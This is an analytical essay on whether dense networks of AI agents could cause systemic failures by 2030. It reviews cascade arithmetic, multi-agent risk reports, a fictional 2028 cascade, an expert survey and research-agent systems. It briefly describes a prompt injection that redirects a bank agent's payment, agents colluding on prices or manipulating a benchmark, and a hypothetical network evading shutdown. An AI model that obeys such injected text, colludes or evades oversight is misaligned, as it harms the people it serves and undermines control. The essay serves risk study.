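# Risks from hyperconnected networks of AI agents by 2030: the arguments for and against near-term systemic threats

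## What an agent network is and how a failure spreads through one

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent network is a set of agents that exchange messages, act on each other's outputs or change an environment they share. Some researchers and executives expect dense agent networks before 2030. They think these networks could speed up science and medicine, but could also fail, or be used in an attack, on a scale that no single agent could reach. Sceptics answer that agents are too unreliable, too loosely connected and too closely supervised for this, or that the incidents so far were ordinary engineering failures. Much of the disagreement is about how, and how fast, a fault spreads from one agent to the next.

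### A bakery, a mill and a bank

Three AI agents working for a bakery chain, a mill and a bank can form an agent network. The bakery's purchasing agent watches the flour stock and orders 40 sacks from the mill. The mill's sales agent quotes a price, books a lorry and sends an invoice. The bank's agent compares the invoice with the bakery's usual spending and pays it. No person at any of the three firms takes part in the transaction.

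Now suppose the sales agent reads 40 sacks as 40 pallets, which is about forty times as much flour. If the purchasing agent checks the invoice against its own order, the fault ends there. But if it accepts the invoice, and the bank's agent takes that acceptance as proof that the invoice is correct and pays it, the bakery has spent its cash and the mill has no flour left for its other customers. Those customers' purchasing agents then rush to buy elsewhere. A failure that spreads like this, with each failing part making others fail, is called a cascade.

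A systemic failure disables or damages a whole sector or several sectors, not only the part where it began. A week in which most food wholesalers could not trust their orders would qualify, but one bakery with too much flour would not.

A network is hyperconnected when most agents can reach many others, across organisations, with little human checking in between. This network is not. In a hyperconnected version, the purchasing agent could approach any mill on the continent, and each mill's agent could approach any haulier and any bank. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the charitable Cooperative AI Foundation, gives reasons to expect networks to move in that direction as agents take over from people. Software costs little to copy, so networks can grow much larger. Agents also answer faster than people, and the links become denser because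 a general-purpose agent can deal with almost any counterpart.

### How agents connect

The most visible link is a direct message. To send one, agents need an agent protocol, a shared technical standard for finding and addressing tools or other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to reach outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets an agent publish a description of what it can do, so that agents from other companies can send it tasks. As late as February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how advanced agents would communicate with one another.

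Messages can carry attacks as well as orders and invoices. In a prompt injection, someone puts text into an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an attacker might add a line at the foot of an invoice telling the bank's agent to use a new account number.

Agents also depend on each other without exchanging messages when one uses what another has produced. For example, one agent's market summary can become the source for a second agent's forecast, which a third agent then uses to decide to buy. In a small test of this, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles (for teenagers, or with jokes) and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It got about 96% right at the start and under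 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. The rate is weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and a request for jokes invites distortion. Still, the losses accumulated without an attack, and no single rewrite looked like a failure.

Agents can also be linked through a shared environment, such as a market, and this is the link people most easily overlook. When the bakery's agent buys forty pallets of flour, the wholesale price rises, and every other purchasing agent that watches the price reacts. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million because each set its price by the other's, though they had no other connection. A firm will not find such a link by inspecting all its agents' messages, and blocking those messages will not remove it.

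### Cascades, common causes and tight coupling

Systemic failure can also happen without a cascade, when many parts fail together because they share a component. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose the bakery's agent, the mill's and the bank's all run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build many different agents. One night the developer issues an update that makes the model misread decimal commas. By morning all three agents are making errors, along with thousands of others, though no fault has passed between them. The shared component could also be a cloud provider.

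Hammond and colleagues think it likely that a small number of similar models will power a great many agents, because only well-funded developers can afford to train the best ones. The models' training data overlap as well, so even agents on rival models may share some blind spots. (They add that newer developers, DeepSeek among them, have recently built competitive models more cheaply, which would help.)

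The two routes need different remedies. Disconnecting the mill's agent stops a cascade that began at the mill but doesn't fix a bad update. Spreading agents over several models limits how many of them a bad update affects, but a false invoice still travels from firm to firm if no agent checks it. The two routes also make each other worse. The bank's agent is supposed to catch what the purchasing agent missed, and it can't if it has the same blind spot.

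How much harm a failure does depends on how tightly the agents are coupled. Coupling is tight when links are so fast or so rigid that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. If the bank's agent holds large payments until an accountant looks at them on Friday, the coupling is loose and the forty pallets lead only to an awkward phone call for the bakery. If the payment settles in seconds and the mill's agent immediately spends the money on grain, the coupling is tight. Firms have a reason to choose tight coupling, since they lose business by waiting. In finance, as Hammond and colleagues point out, competition forces trading agents to act much faster than the people who oversee them.

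Giving people time to override an automated system may not prevent a failure. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, and they trusted it.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number. The same measure works for faults, where it is the average number of further failures that one failure causes. It suits agents built on language models because their reactions are a matter of chance. In an essay, Vincent Boulanin and two co-authors at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, stress that the same input to such an agent may not always produce the same output.

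Suppose that each agent feeds 10 others, and that each of those has an 8% chance of taking over a fault and passing it on. One failure then causes 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 further failures on average. Those cause 0.64 more, those 0.512, and so on. The expected total, with the original failure included, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

Five failures, and then the cascade is over.

At 12% the reproduction number is 1.2, so each round of failures is larger than the one before. The expected total passes 1,000 after 29 rounds. Growth continues until someone stops it or most of the agents the fault reaches have already failed.

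The expected total rises steeply near 10%. At 9% it is 10 failures, at 9.5% it is 20, at 9.9% it is 100, and at 10% the formula no longer applies. A modest loosening of checks can therefore turn a network where failures die out into one where they can keep spreading, with little warning.

Even when the reproduction number is above 1, a fault can die out by chance. In a large network with random links, where every agent has 10 links in and 10 links out and each link has a 12% chance of passing the fault on, the probability *q* that the fault dies out early solves *q* = (0.88 + 0.12*q*)¹⁰, which gives about 0.66. The remaining third or so of faults each reach about a third of the agents before there are too few unaffected agents left to sustain the spread. A handful of small incidents that went nowhere is therefore weak evidence that a network's reproduction number is below 1.

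All of this assumes that every agent has the same number of links and that the chances are independent. Real networks break both assumptions.

Faults can spread faster when some agents have many more links than others. If nine agents in ten have 2 links each way and the tenth has 82, the average is still 10. But a fault is far more likely to reach the agent that 82 others feed, and that agent can then pass it to 82 more. Weighting each agent by how often faults reach it gives an average of 67.6 outgoing links. With an 8% chance of a fault passing along each link, the reproduction number is 5.4, rather than the 0.8 given by the simple average. Clustering has the opposite effect. If a firm's agents mostly talk among themselves, a fault keeps reaching agents it has already hit, so it spreads more slowly than the simple average suggests.

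The simple picture is even less accurate when agents' failures depend on one another. An 8% chance on every link can mean that each agent independently lets through 8 faults in 100, or that all the agents run on one model, which stops 92 faults in 100 at the first step and lets the other 8 spread everywhere. In both cases, one failure causes 0.8 further failures on average in the first round. But in a connected network of 10,000 agents, the expected total is about 800 failures with the shared model, compared with 5 when the chances are independent. Nearly all of the 800 comes from the few faults that spread to every agent, so someone who watched such a network for a month might well see only harmless faults.

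The reproduction number also doesn't measure how long each round of spread takes. Twenty-nine rounds take about a month if agents pass work on once a day, and about half an hour if they do it once a minute.

The 8% and 12% are invented. To measure the real figure, someone would have to put agents from different developers together and plant faults among them. According to SIPRI's essay, which the Cooperative AI Foundation funded, most safety evaluation takes place inside individual laboratories, and no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents interact with each other's.

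### What can go wrong between agents

The arithmetic assumes that a fault has already occurred. Hammond and colleagues tried to list the sources of trouble between agents, and they name three failure modes and seven risk factors that can cause them. The failure modes depend on the agents' goals and on whether people want the agents to cooperate. The first three rows of the table below are the failure modes, and all the examples are taken from Hammond and colleagues.

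| | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal and still fail to act together | Driving models trained on US or Indian rules failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without that training |
| Conflict | Agents with differing goals miss an outcome that would have helped some and hurt none | Language models that shared fishing grounds, pasture or a pollution limit ruined the resource in nearly half of runs, even with the best of 15 models |
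| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose 28% in markets with two stations |
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows what others don't, and may mislead them | A trading agent that aimed only at profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or links change how the whole group behaves | News articles lost accuracy over repeated AI rewrites |
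| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour unwanted traits | Across generations that inherited strategies, cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined from about 70%, while Claude agents stayed at 80–90% |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops | Trading algorithms amplified the US stock market's flash crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make ones that nobody can undo | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system would have launched nuclear missiles if the leadership were out of action |
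| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | None; the authors call the subject speculative |
| Multi-agent security | Many agents give attackers new methods and new targets | A strong, well-guarded model and a weak, unguarded one together wrote vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either alone |

The list covers more than the two routes to systemic failure. Common-cause failure and the spread of errors both fall under network effects, tight coupling falls mostly under destabilising dynamics, and deliberately planted faults fall under multi-agent security. Collusion fits neither route, because a network of colluding agents can do harm across a sector without any of them failing. As far as anyone knows, the petrol stations' algorithms worked as intended, and drivers paid more.

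According to the paper, more capable agents should also miscoordinate less, because they communicate better and reason better about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

The report's evidence is uneven. It has thirteen case studies: seven from other people's research, three from its own experiments, and three from history. None of the historical cases (the petrol stations, the flash crash and Dead Hand) involved an agent built on a language model. The driving experiment used models trained on incompatible rules, so a clash was almost built in. It shows that agents which work well separately can fail together, but not how often they would. In *New Report*, the announcement of 19 February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's staff acknowledged that most of these dynamics "have not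 yet emerged".

Ten months later, three researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute for communication systems, examined the part of the problem that concerns whole sectors. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes 17 risks in seven categories. It defines a risk as systemic if it significantly impairs a large part of a system that combines people and technology, or could seriously damage social values, assets or goods. This definition covers slow harm, such as the loss of trust in a welfare office, as well as a blackout.

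Darius and colleagues' most useful addition is to distinguish risks by when they appear. Some belong to a network's first days, when an early mistake can become entrenched. In their welfare scenario, one authority's agent wrongly marks a claimant as high-risk, other authorities' agents adopt the label, and each later decision cites the earlier ones as support. The agents seem to agree, but only because they share data and methods. Other risks appear after a network has run for a long time, as agents settle into the same bad habit. One of these is strong coupling, in which agents copy others that they rely on, even when those others are doing harm. It differs from tight coupling because the problem is trust rather than speed. In the arithmetic above, trust raises the chance that a fault crosses each link.

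They also include a risk of exit, which they say earlier work had not covered. Agents that no longer trust the rest of a network may leave it, and if enough of them leave, the network stops working. Disconnecting is the obvious response to a cascade, but it can also do harm. If the banks' agents had stopped accepting invoices from any mill after the forty pallets, they would have protected the banks but halted the flour trade.

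Darius and colleagues drew their list of risks from published research, illustrative examples and two scenarios they constructed, not from measurement. Their electricity grid scenario assumes AI agents at every level from the household to the cross-border power line, whereas human operators run the control rooms today. Their welfare scenario extends real scandals, including the Dutch fraud-scoring system SyRI and Australia's Robodebt scheme, but those involved automated decision systems rather than networks of agents. The resulting taxonomy is a guide to what to look for and gives no probabilities. They say the list is not comprehensive, and they leave prevention to later work.

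### Three questions for every case

People give little authority to an agent that can't finish a task unattended, so its faults do little harm. They give a more capable agent access to the company's bank account, so its faults can do more harm. But a more capable agent may also be better at noticing that an invoice is absurd, which can lower the chance that a failure spreads.

How much the links between agents matter depends on the type of failure. For a cascade, the average number of links per agent, adjusted for heavily linked agents, multiplied by the chance that a link passes on a fault, must be at least close to 1. Links matter little in a common-cause failure, where the damage depends on how many agents share a model or provider and what those agents control.

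At a reproduction number of 1.2, the number of new failures doubles about every four steps. Repairs can keep up if those four steps take longer than people need to notice the fault, trace it to an agent and take that agent out of service without stopping the work that depends on it.

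## Predictions of systemic failure before 2030

Nobody has measured how readily a fault spreads between agents from different companies, so people who predict a systemic failure have to argue without that data. One prediction is a short piece of fiction, another is a philosophical argument, and a third comes from a survey of experts. Only the fiction gives a date before 2030. The philosopher estimates about 2030 to 2035, and the experts were looking ahead to late 2030.

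### The Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article of November 2025, opens with an imagined disaster in July 2028. A minor bug hits a provider that many of the largest internet services use to manage their traffic, much as in the real outages of October and November 2025. The services' agents respond by starting servers at other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow service for existing ones. A copy of the article is on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, whose book *Rewiring Democracy* it discusses.

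Firms that have their own servers switch to them. Electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Millions of cloud-connected driverless vehicles pull over, blocking ambulances and fire engines. Millions of private investors have set their trading agents to exploit unusual price movements, and the agents' strategies react to one another. Order returns after days of chaos, a shutdown of every market and a huge effort by IT teams. By then hundreds of people have died and shares have lost trillions of dollars in value.

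This scenario begins with a common-cause failure, in which many services fail together because they share one provider. The failure then cascades, even though each agent does roughly what its owner wanted. Nobody attacks anything, unlike in the internet-wide botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast.

Much of the automation in the story already exists in a simpler form.

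| Step in the story | Automation that exists | What the story assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A bug at one provider disables many services | Shared traffic management, which has failed before | Nothing new |
| Agents move the services to other cloud companies | Software that adds servers or switches to a prepared standby under fixed rules | Agents at many firms that can choose a new provider and move there unaided |
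| Other cloud companies lock customers out | Filters that slow or block suspicious traffic | Agents that shut out genuine customers at several companies at once, and engineers who don't reverse this in time |
| Utilities impose blackouts | Relays that disconnect customers when the grid is close to collapse; human operators run the control rooms | A large jump in demand, and agents with authority to order blackouts |
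| Vehicles block the roads | Robotaxi fleets in some cities | Millions of vehicles that can't continue without the cloud |
| Trading agents throw markets into turmoil | Trading algorithms, mostly at professional firms | Millions of private investors' agents, free to invent strategies |

The move to other cloud companies and the lock-outs are the easiest steps to imagine. They could happen without AI agents, since fixed rules could also flood a second provider and set off its defences. But agents could increase the number of firms that respond this way. Arranging a standby with a second cloud company takes engineers, whom a small firm may not have. If an agent could do the work cheaply, thousands of firms might add such a link, and nobody would have planned for them all to use it at once.

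The lock-outs could still end sooner than in the story. Engineers at the other cloud companies would soon hear that a large provider was down, and their sales departments would want to let the new customers in. A more capable agent might also work out for itself that the flood came from stranded businesses.

The blackouts are the least plausible step. Moving a firm's computing from a cloud data centre to its own basement doesn't double the work. Electricity demand might rise somewhat, because idle cloud machines still draw power and the firm's own machines may be less efficient. The demand would also shift to different places, which could strain a local network. But grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, and the extra demand would have to exceed those reserves.

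If each of the five steps after the bug had an even chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole story once the bug had struck would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The writer can fairly reply that the details aren't the point. The article describes a wide range of uses for agents in government, law and business, and the writer expects that even a small fraction of them would make the world much less predictable. If there were 22 independent routes to disaster, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one coming about would be roughly 50%. The argument therefore depends mainly on how many workable routes exist, which a single story can't establish.

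The writer also warns that agents are hard to stop because they "can learn and rewrite themselves as they go". This overstates what most agents now in use can do. An agent may change its notes or its code, but the underlying model usually stays the same until the developer updates it.

A better point in the article is that most reports on the risks of agents come from consultancies and cloud companies, which sell protection to individual organisations. No organisation will pay to protect everyone else, so a shortage of forecasts of system-wide failure is poor evidence that the risk is small.

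### The Global Brain Argument

The agents of July 2028 add up to a mess that nobody steers. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, considers whether such a collection could become something more like a mind. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI continues to improve until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system. This may be a superintelligence, which outdoes people at everything, or a "savant", which far outdoes them at some things but has serious weaknesses.
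2. At least one such system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the world's internet that includes, or cooperates with, leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in this system, which means that they supply it with information and also respond to what it sends back.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain. The argument is valid because its fourth premise is that the conclusion follows from the other three.

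Schneider thinks the premise about hyperintelligence is already true, since she counts today's language models as savants. She also thinks people are already nodes, even without brain implants, because a social media platform can use a phone to record what holds a user's attention, adjust what it shows, and record the response.

The weakest premise is that a global brain exists, and Schneider doesn't claim to have established it. She writes that it is difficult to tell whether one already exists because it could have hidden capacities. She expects the premise to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue. She finished the paper in January 2025, so most of that period falls after 2030.

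Her definition also makes the premise easier to satisfy than it sounds. A global brain must be a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts adjust to each other and to their surroundings, as in an economy. It must draw on much of the internet's content, have many of the capacities of a human brain, such as memory and prediction, and include nodes such as data centres, sensors and people. It must also either pursue goals of its own or be under an organisation's control, in which case Schneider calls it "leashed in". A tightly integrated set of Google services that did exactly what Google wanted could therefore qualify, and the conclusion would then be true even though nothing had failed.

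Schneider argues that failure could result from what she calls the megasystem control problem, which she first described with Kyle Kilian in 2023. Each company can test and correct its own AI services, but services from rival companies also affect each other, and no company or government has the authority to control the combination. She compares the usual approach of studying AI systems one at a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

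She adds that it may be hard to find where such a network begins and ends, because a single app can belong to several networks that each use its data differently. An engineer can't disconnect a failing network without knowing which agents are in it.

Schneider expects these combinations to show weak emergence, a term she takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it arises from the parts of a system but is unexpected given the principles that govern those parts. For example, a traffic jam has no goal, but it can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Someone who knew only how individual drivers brake might not expect that.

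Showing that a network has goals of its own takes much more evidence. Suppose a thousand purchasing agents hoard flour because each sees the others buying. The hoarding may surprise everyone, but it stops once the agents' warehouses are full. If the agents together kept finding new ways to hoard whenever people blocked the old ones, and neither their owners' instructions nor any single agent's aims explained this, there would be some reason to say that the network had a goal.

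Schneider's "agential" global brain would act without continuous human oversight and might get around attempts to stop it. She doesn't require it to have beliefs or desires. Her evidence mostly supports the more modest claim that combinations of AI systems are hard to predict. In one of her examples, OpenAI had two teams of AI players compete at hide-and-seek, and they learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. The tactic surprised people, but it was a new way to win a game that OpenAI's researchers had designed, with a goal they had set.

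The July 2028 cascade requires only weak emergence, so someone can reject the idea of a global brain with a will of its own and still worry about cascades.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected probability estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study's core team came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

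The survey covered 24 risks. Experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected from each risk they rated over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage that is harder to measure, such as the global collapse of democracy.

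"Multi-agent risks" is one of the 24. Its definition, which includes cascades as only one item, largely overlaps with Hammond and colleagues' list.

The paper's text gives no separate percentage for multi-agent risks. Even with mitigations, it puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks, and above 10% for five named risks, which don't include multi-agent risks. The figure for multi-agent risks with mitigations should therefore be between 5% and about 10%.

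The highest figure is for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that could cause mass harm through means such as deception, weapons development and cyberattacks. The experts' average estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The 12% is the fair comparison for multi-agent risks, because the 21.5% applies only if nobody takes additional precautions.

These are alarming numbers for a five-year period, and there are several reasons not to take them at face value.

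Each figure is an average of personal beliefs, so a few high answers can raise it. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 60%, the average is 6.9%, even though most of them think a catastrophe very unlikely. Something similar may have happened here, since Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

The method of answering may also have raised the lowest figures. Someone with 100 points to spread over five boxes can easily put five in the last one, but has no natural way to express a chance of one in ten thousand. The 24 risks include "exposure to toxic content" and "unequal performance across groups", meaning AI that works less well for some people than for others. Experts who rated these gave each an average chance of at least 5%, even with mitigations, of causing a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths. They may have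 had good reasons, but if the least alarming risks score 5%, a figure slightly above 5% for multi-agent risks is weak evidence about the danger from agents.

Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, a surprisingly large number for such a young subject. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own field, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The experts also weren't chosen for their forecasting accuracy. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

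The order changed when all the experts, whatever their field, could choose up to three top concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by that measure and twentieth by severity.

The scale treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that US regulators use, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The scale also leaves a gap between its severe and catastrophic categories, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. The gap appeared when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some existing harms cost more than $10 billion each year.

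In the July 2028 story, for example, hundreds of deaths would fall well short of catastrophic on the scale for physical harm. The trillions of dollars wiped off share prices could count as catastrophic on the scale for financial loss, if an expert accepted a fall in share prices as a loss. Two experts could therefore both write 10% while one pictured a week of heavy losses for investors and the other pictured a million deaths.

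In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the upper end of that range. But the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly. One required 800 million deaths, while the survey required 1 million or a large financial loss. This difference must explain some of the gap, and differences in who answered may explain some too, but nobody can tell how much each contributes.

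The researchers find some support for the survey in forecasting platforms, whose estimates they say are within an order of magnitude of the survey's. This is loose agreement, since anything from 0.5% to 50% is within an order of magnitude of 5%. The platform question they cite also covers any event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and that death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs.

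The survey is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how likely a catastrophe is. The same is true of an earlier survey. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports how specialists ranked areas of AI safety and security research, with each area scored by its importance multiplied by how much progress seemed possible. Work on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly. But an area can score well because a modest grant would achieve a lot there, so a high rank is weak evidence of how soon agents might cause a disaster.

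The experts' views on who would suffer seem hard to reconcile with the July 2028 story, in which the disaster starts at an infrastructure provider. The experts judged companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data to be only minimally vulnerable to most AI risks, and rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. The two views are compatible if a failure at a provider can harm others without harming the provider much, but in that case the provider may have too little reason to prevent it.

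### Why the 24 figures can't be added

The 24 risks each have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but these probabilities can't be added to get an overall probability, because the total would exceed 100%. With mitigations, the five highest figures are 12%, 12%, 12%, 11% and 11%, which add up to 58%. The other nineteen are at least 5% each and add at least 95%, bringing the total to at least 153%.

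The sum goes wrong because it counts the same disaster more than once. The July 2028 cascade would be a multi-agent failure, but an expert could also put it under overreliance on AI or under AI's lack of robustness. For any two risks A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term removes the double counting, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts to estimate it. They warn that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

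The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how much the risks overlap, which is unknown. If they overlapped completely, so that any catastrophe would also be a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the chance would be 12% with mitigations. If each risk had exactly a 5% chance and all were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would reach 100%. Even this range assumes that the 24 figures form one consistent set of beliefs, but a different group of experts supplied each figure.

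There are good reasons to doubt that the risks are independent. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes how harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power could make each other worse, until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. If he is right, catastrophes would tend to cluster. For the same 24 figures, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether would then be higher than independence implies, but if one catastrophe did happen, there would more likely be several.

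One expert in the Delphi study similarly described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If so, the figures for cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and unreliable AI already include some of the danger from agent networks, and the missing percentage for multi-agent risks would capture only part of the total.

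## Agent networks in scientific research

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who has also forecast an internet-wide botnet, guesses that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Even if it arrived in 2026, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2031 and 2036. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought powerful AI could be one or two years away.

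Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a shortage of talent limits the rate, because the same few people tend to make these discoveries and could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He expects that enough AIs doing research would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

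He accepts that cells will still grow at their own pace and that trials in people can take years. If waiting takes up a fraction *f* of a project, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting and everything else becomes 100 times faster, the whole project goes 4.8 times faster, and even greater intelligence couldn't make it more than 5 times faster. Amodei answers that most discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once. That could bring ten times as many discoveries a year without any single project going ten times faster. But laboratories would have to run far more experiments or choose them far better.

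Amodei's millions of copies could do much of this without communicating with each other. Communication matters more in "collective AI", which Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues outlined in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2024. Each AI unit would keep learning after its release and share what it learned with the others. This would be a large change, because current models learn mostly during training. In its announcement, Loughborough University, where Soltoggio works, gave the example of a unit that detects a cyberattack and prompts the whole network to respond. The university gave no date for any of this.

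Soltoggio and colleagues acknowledge that unethical or illicit knowledge could spread quickly too. Their safeguard is that each unit keeps its own objectives, so that a few large systems can't dominate. This does little against an honest mistake, because agents from a hundred laboratories may all accept the same wrong measurement even if their objectives differ.

### How Google's Co-Scientist works

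Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a working network of research agents, all of which run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. It works like this:

1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints. A Supervisor agent divides the work into tasks and allocates computing time.
2. A Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
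3. A Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would, using web search.
4. A Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have.
5. A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates, while an Evolution agent combines or simplifies the best ones and enters the new versions in the tournament.
6. A Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and passes them to the other agents for the next round. At the end, it writes an overview for the scientist.

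The scientist can add ideas or criticise the agents' ideas at any point. Because none of the agents carries out experiments, a high Elo rating means only that the Ranking agent repeatedly ranked a hypothesis above others, and a wrong idea with a persuasive explanation can be rated highly.

The scientists asked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked suggestions and chose five to test on cells in the laboratory. The scientists also asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, and the experts chose three of those. The team tested drug combinations too, and looked for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue.

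| Request | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 inhibited the cancer cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against leukaemia | 3 | 1 inhibited the cancer cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 | 5 clearly reinforced each other in one cell line and 3 in another, with 2 doing so in both |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | 3 | Drugs aimed at 2 of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells |

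Four successes among eight single drugs is a respectable result, but it's hard to know how much the agents added without a comparable set that oncologists picked unaided. KIRA6, the one success without earlier evidence, had mixed results. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a line of non-leukaemia cells, which is promising. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than enough to halve the growth of the non-leukaemia cells.

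*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against reading such results as a broader discovery. They support the narrower claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that did well in laboratory dishes. Gottweis and colleagues say much the same and stress that success with cells doesn't guarantee success in patients.

In another test, Co-Scientist took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched what a research group had found in the laboratory but not yet published.

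It is unclear whether Co-Scientist needed seven kinds of agent. The researchers tested its parts separately and found that several helped. With web search, for example, the Reflection agent filtered out implausible hypotheses that only looked new. Yet Gottweis and colleagues also report that two single models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive on Co-Scientist's own rating system while using much less computing time. Human experts also ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ordering would have given 2.5.

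The Virtual Lab, another network, resembles a research group. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a lead agent that sets the agenda, specialist agents such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, and a critic that looks for errors. The agents combined existing design programs into a sequence and used it to modify four known nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. In laboratory tests, two of the resulting 92 designs had gained the ability to bind to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. Binding is an early step towards a drug, since a molecule can bind to a virus without stopping it. Specialised software did much of the design work, and a single capable agent could probably have run it.

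Neither network is hyperconnected. Each belongs to one project, and a person reads the final results, so there are few ways for a mistake to spread beyond the project. In Co-Scientist, however, the agents that propose and review hypotheses run on the same model and may miss the same errors.

### 722 manuscripts and an enzyme

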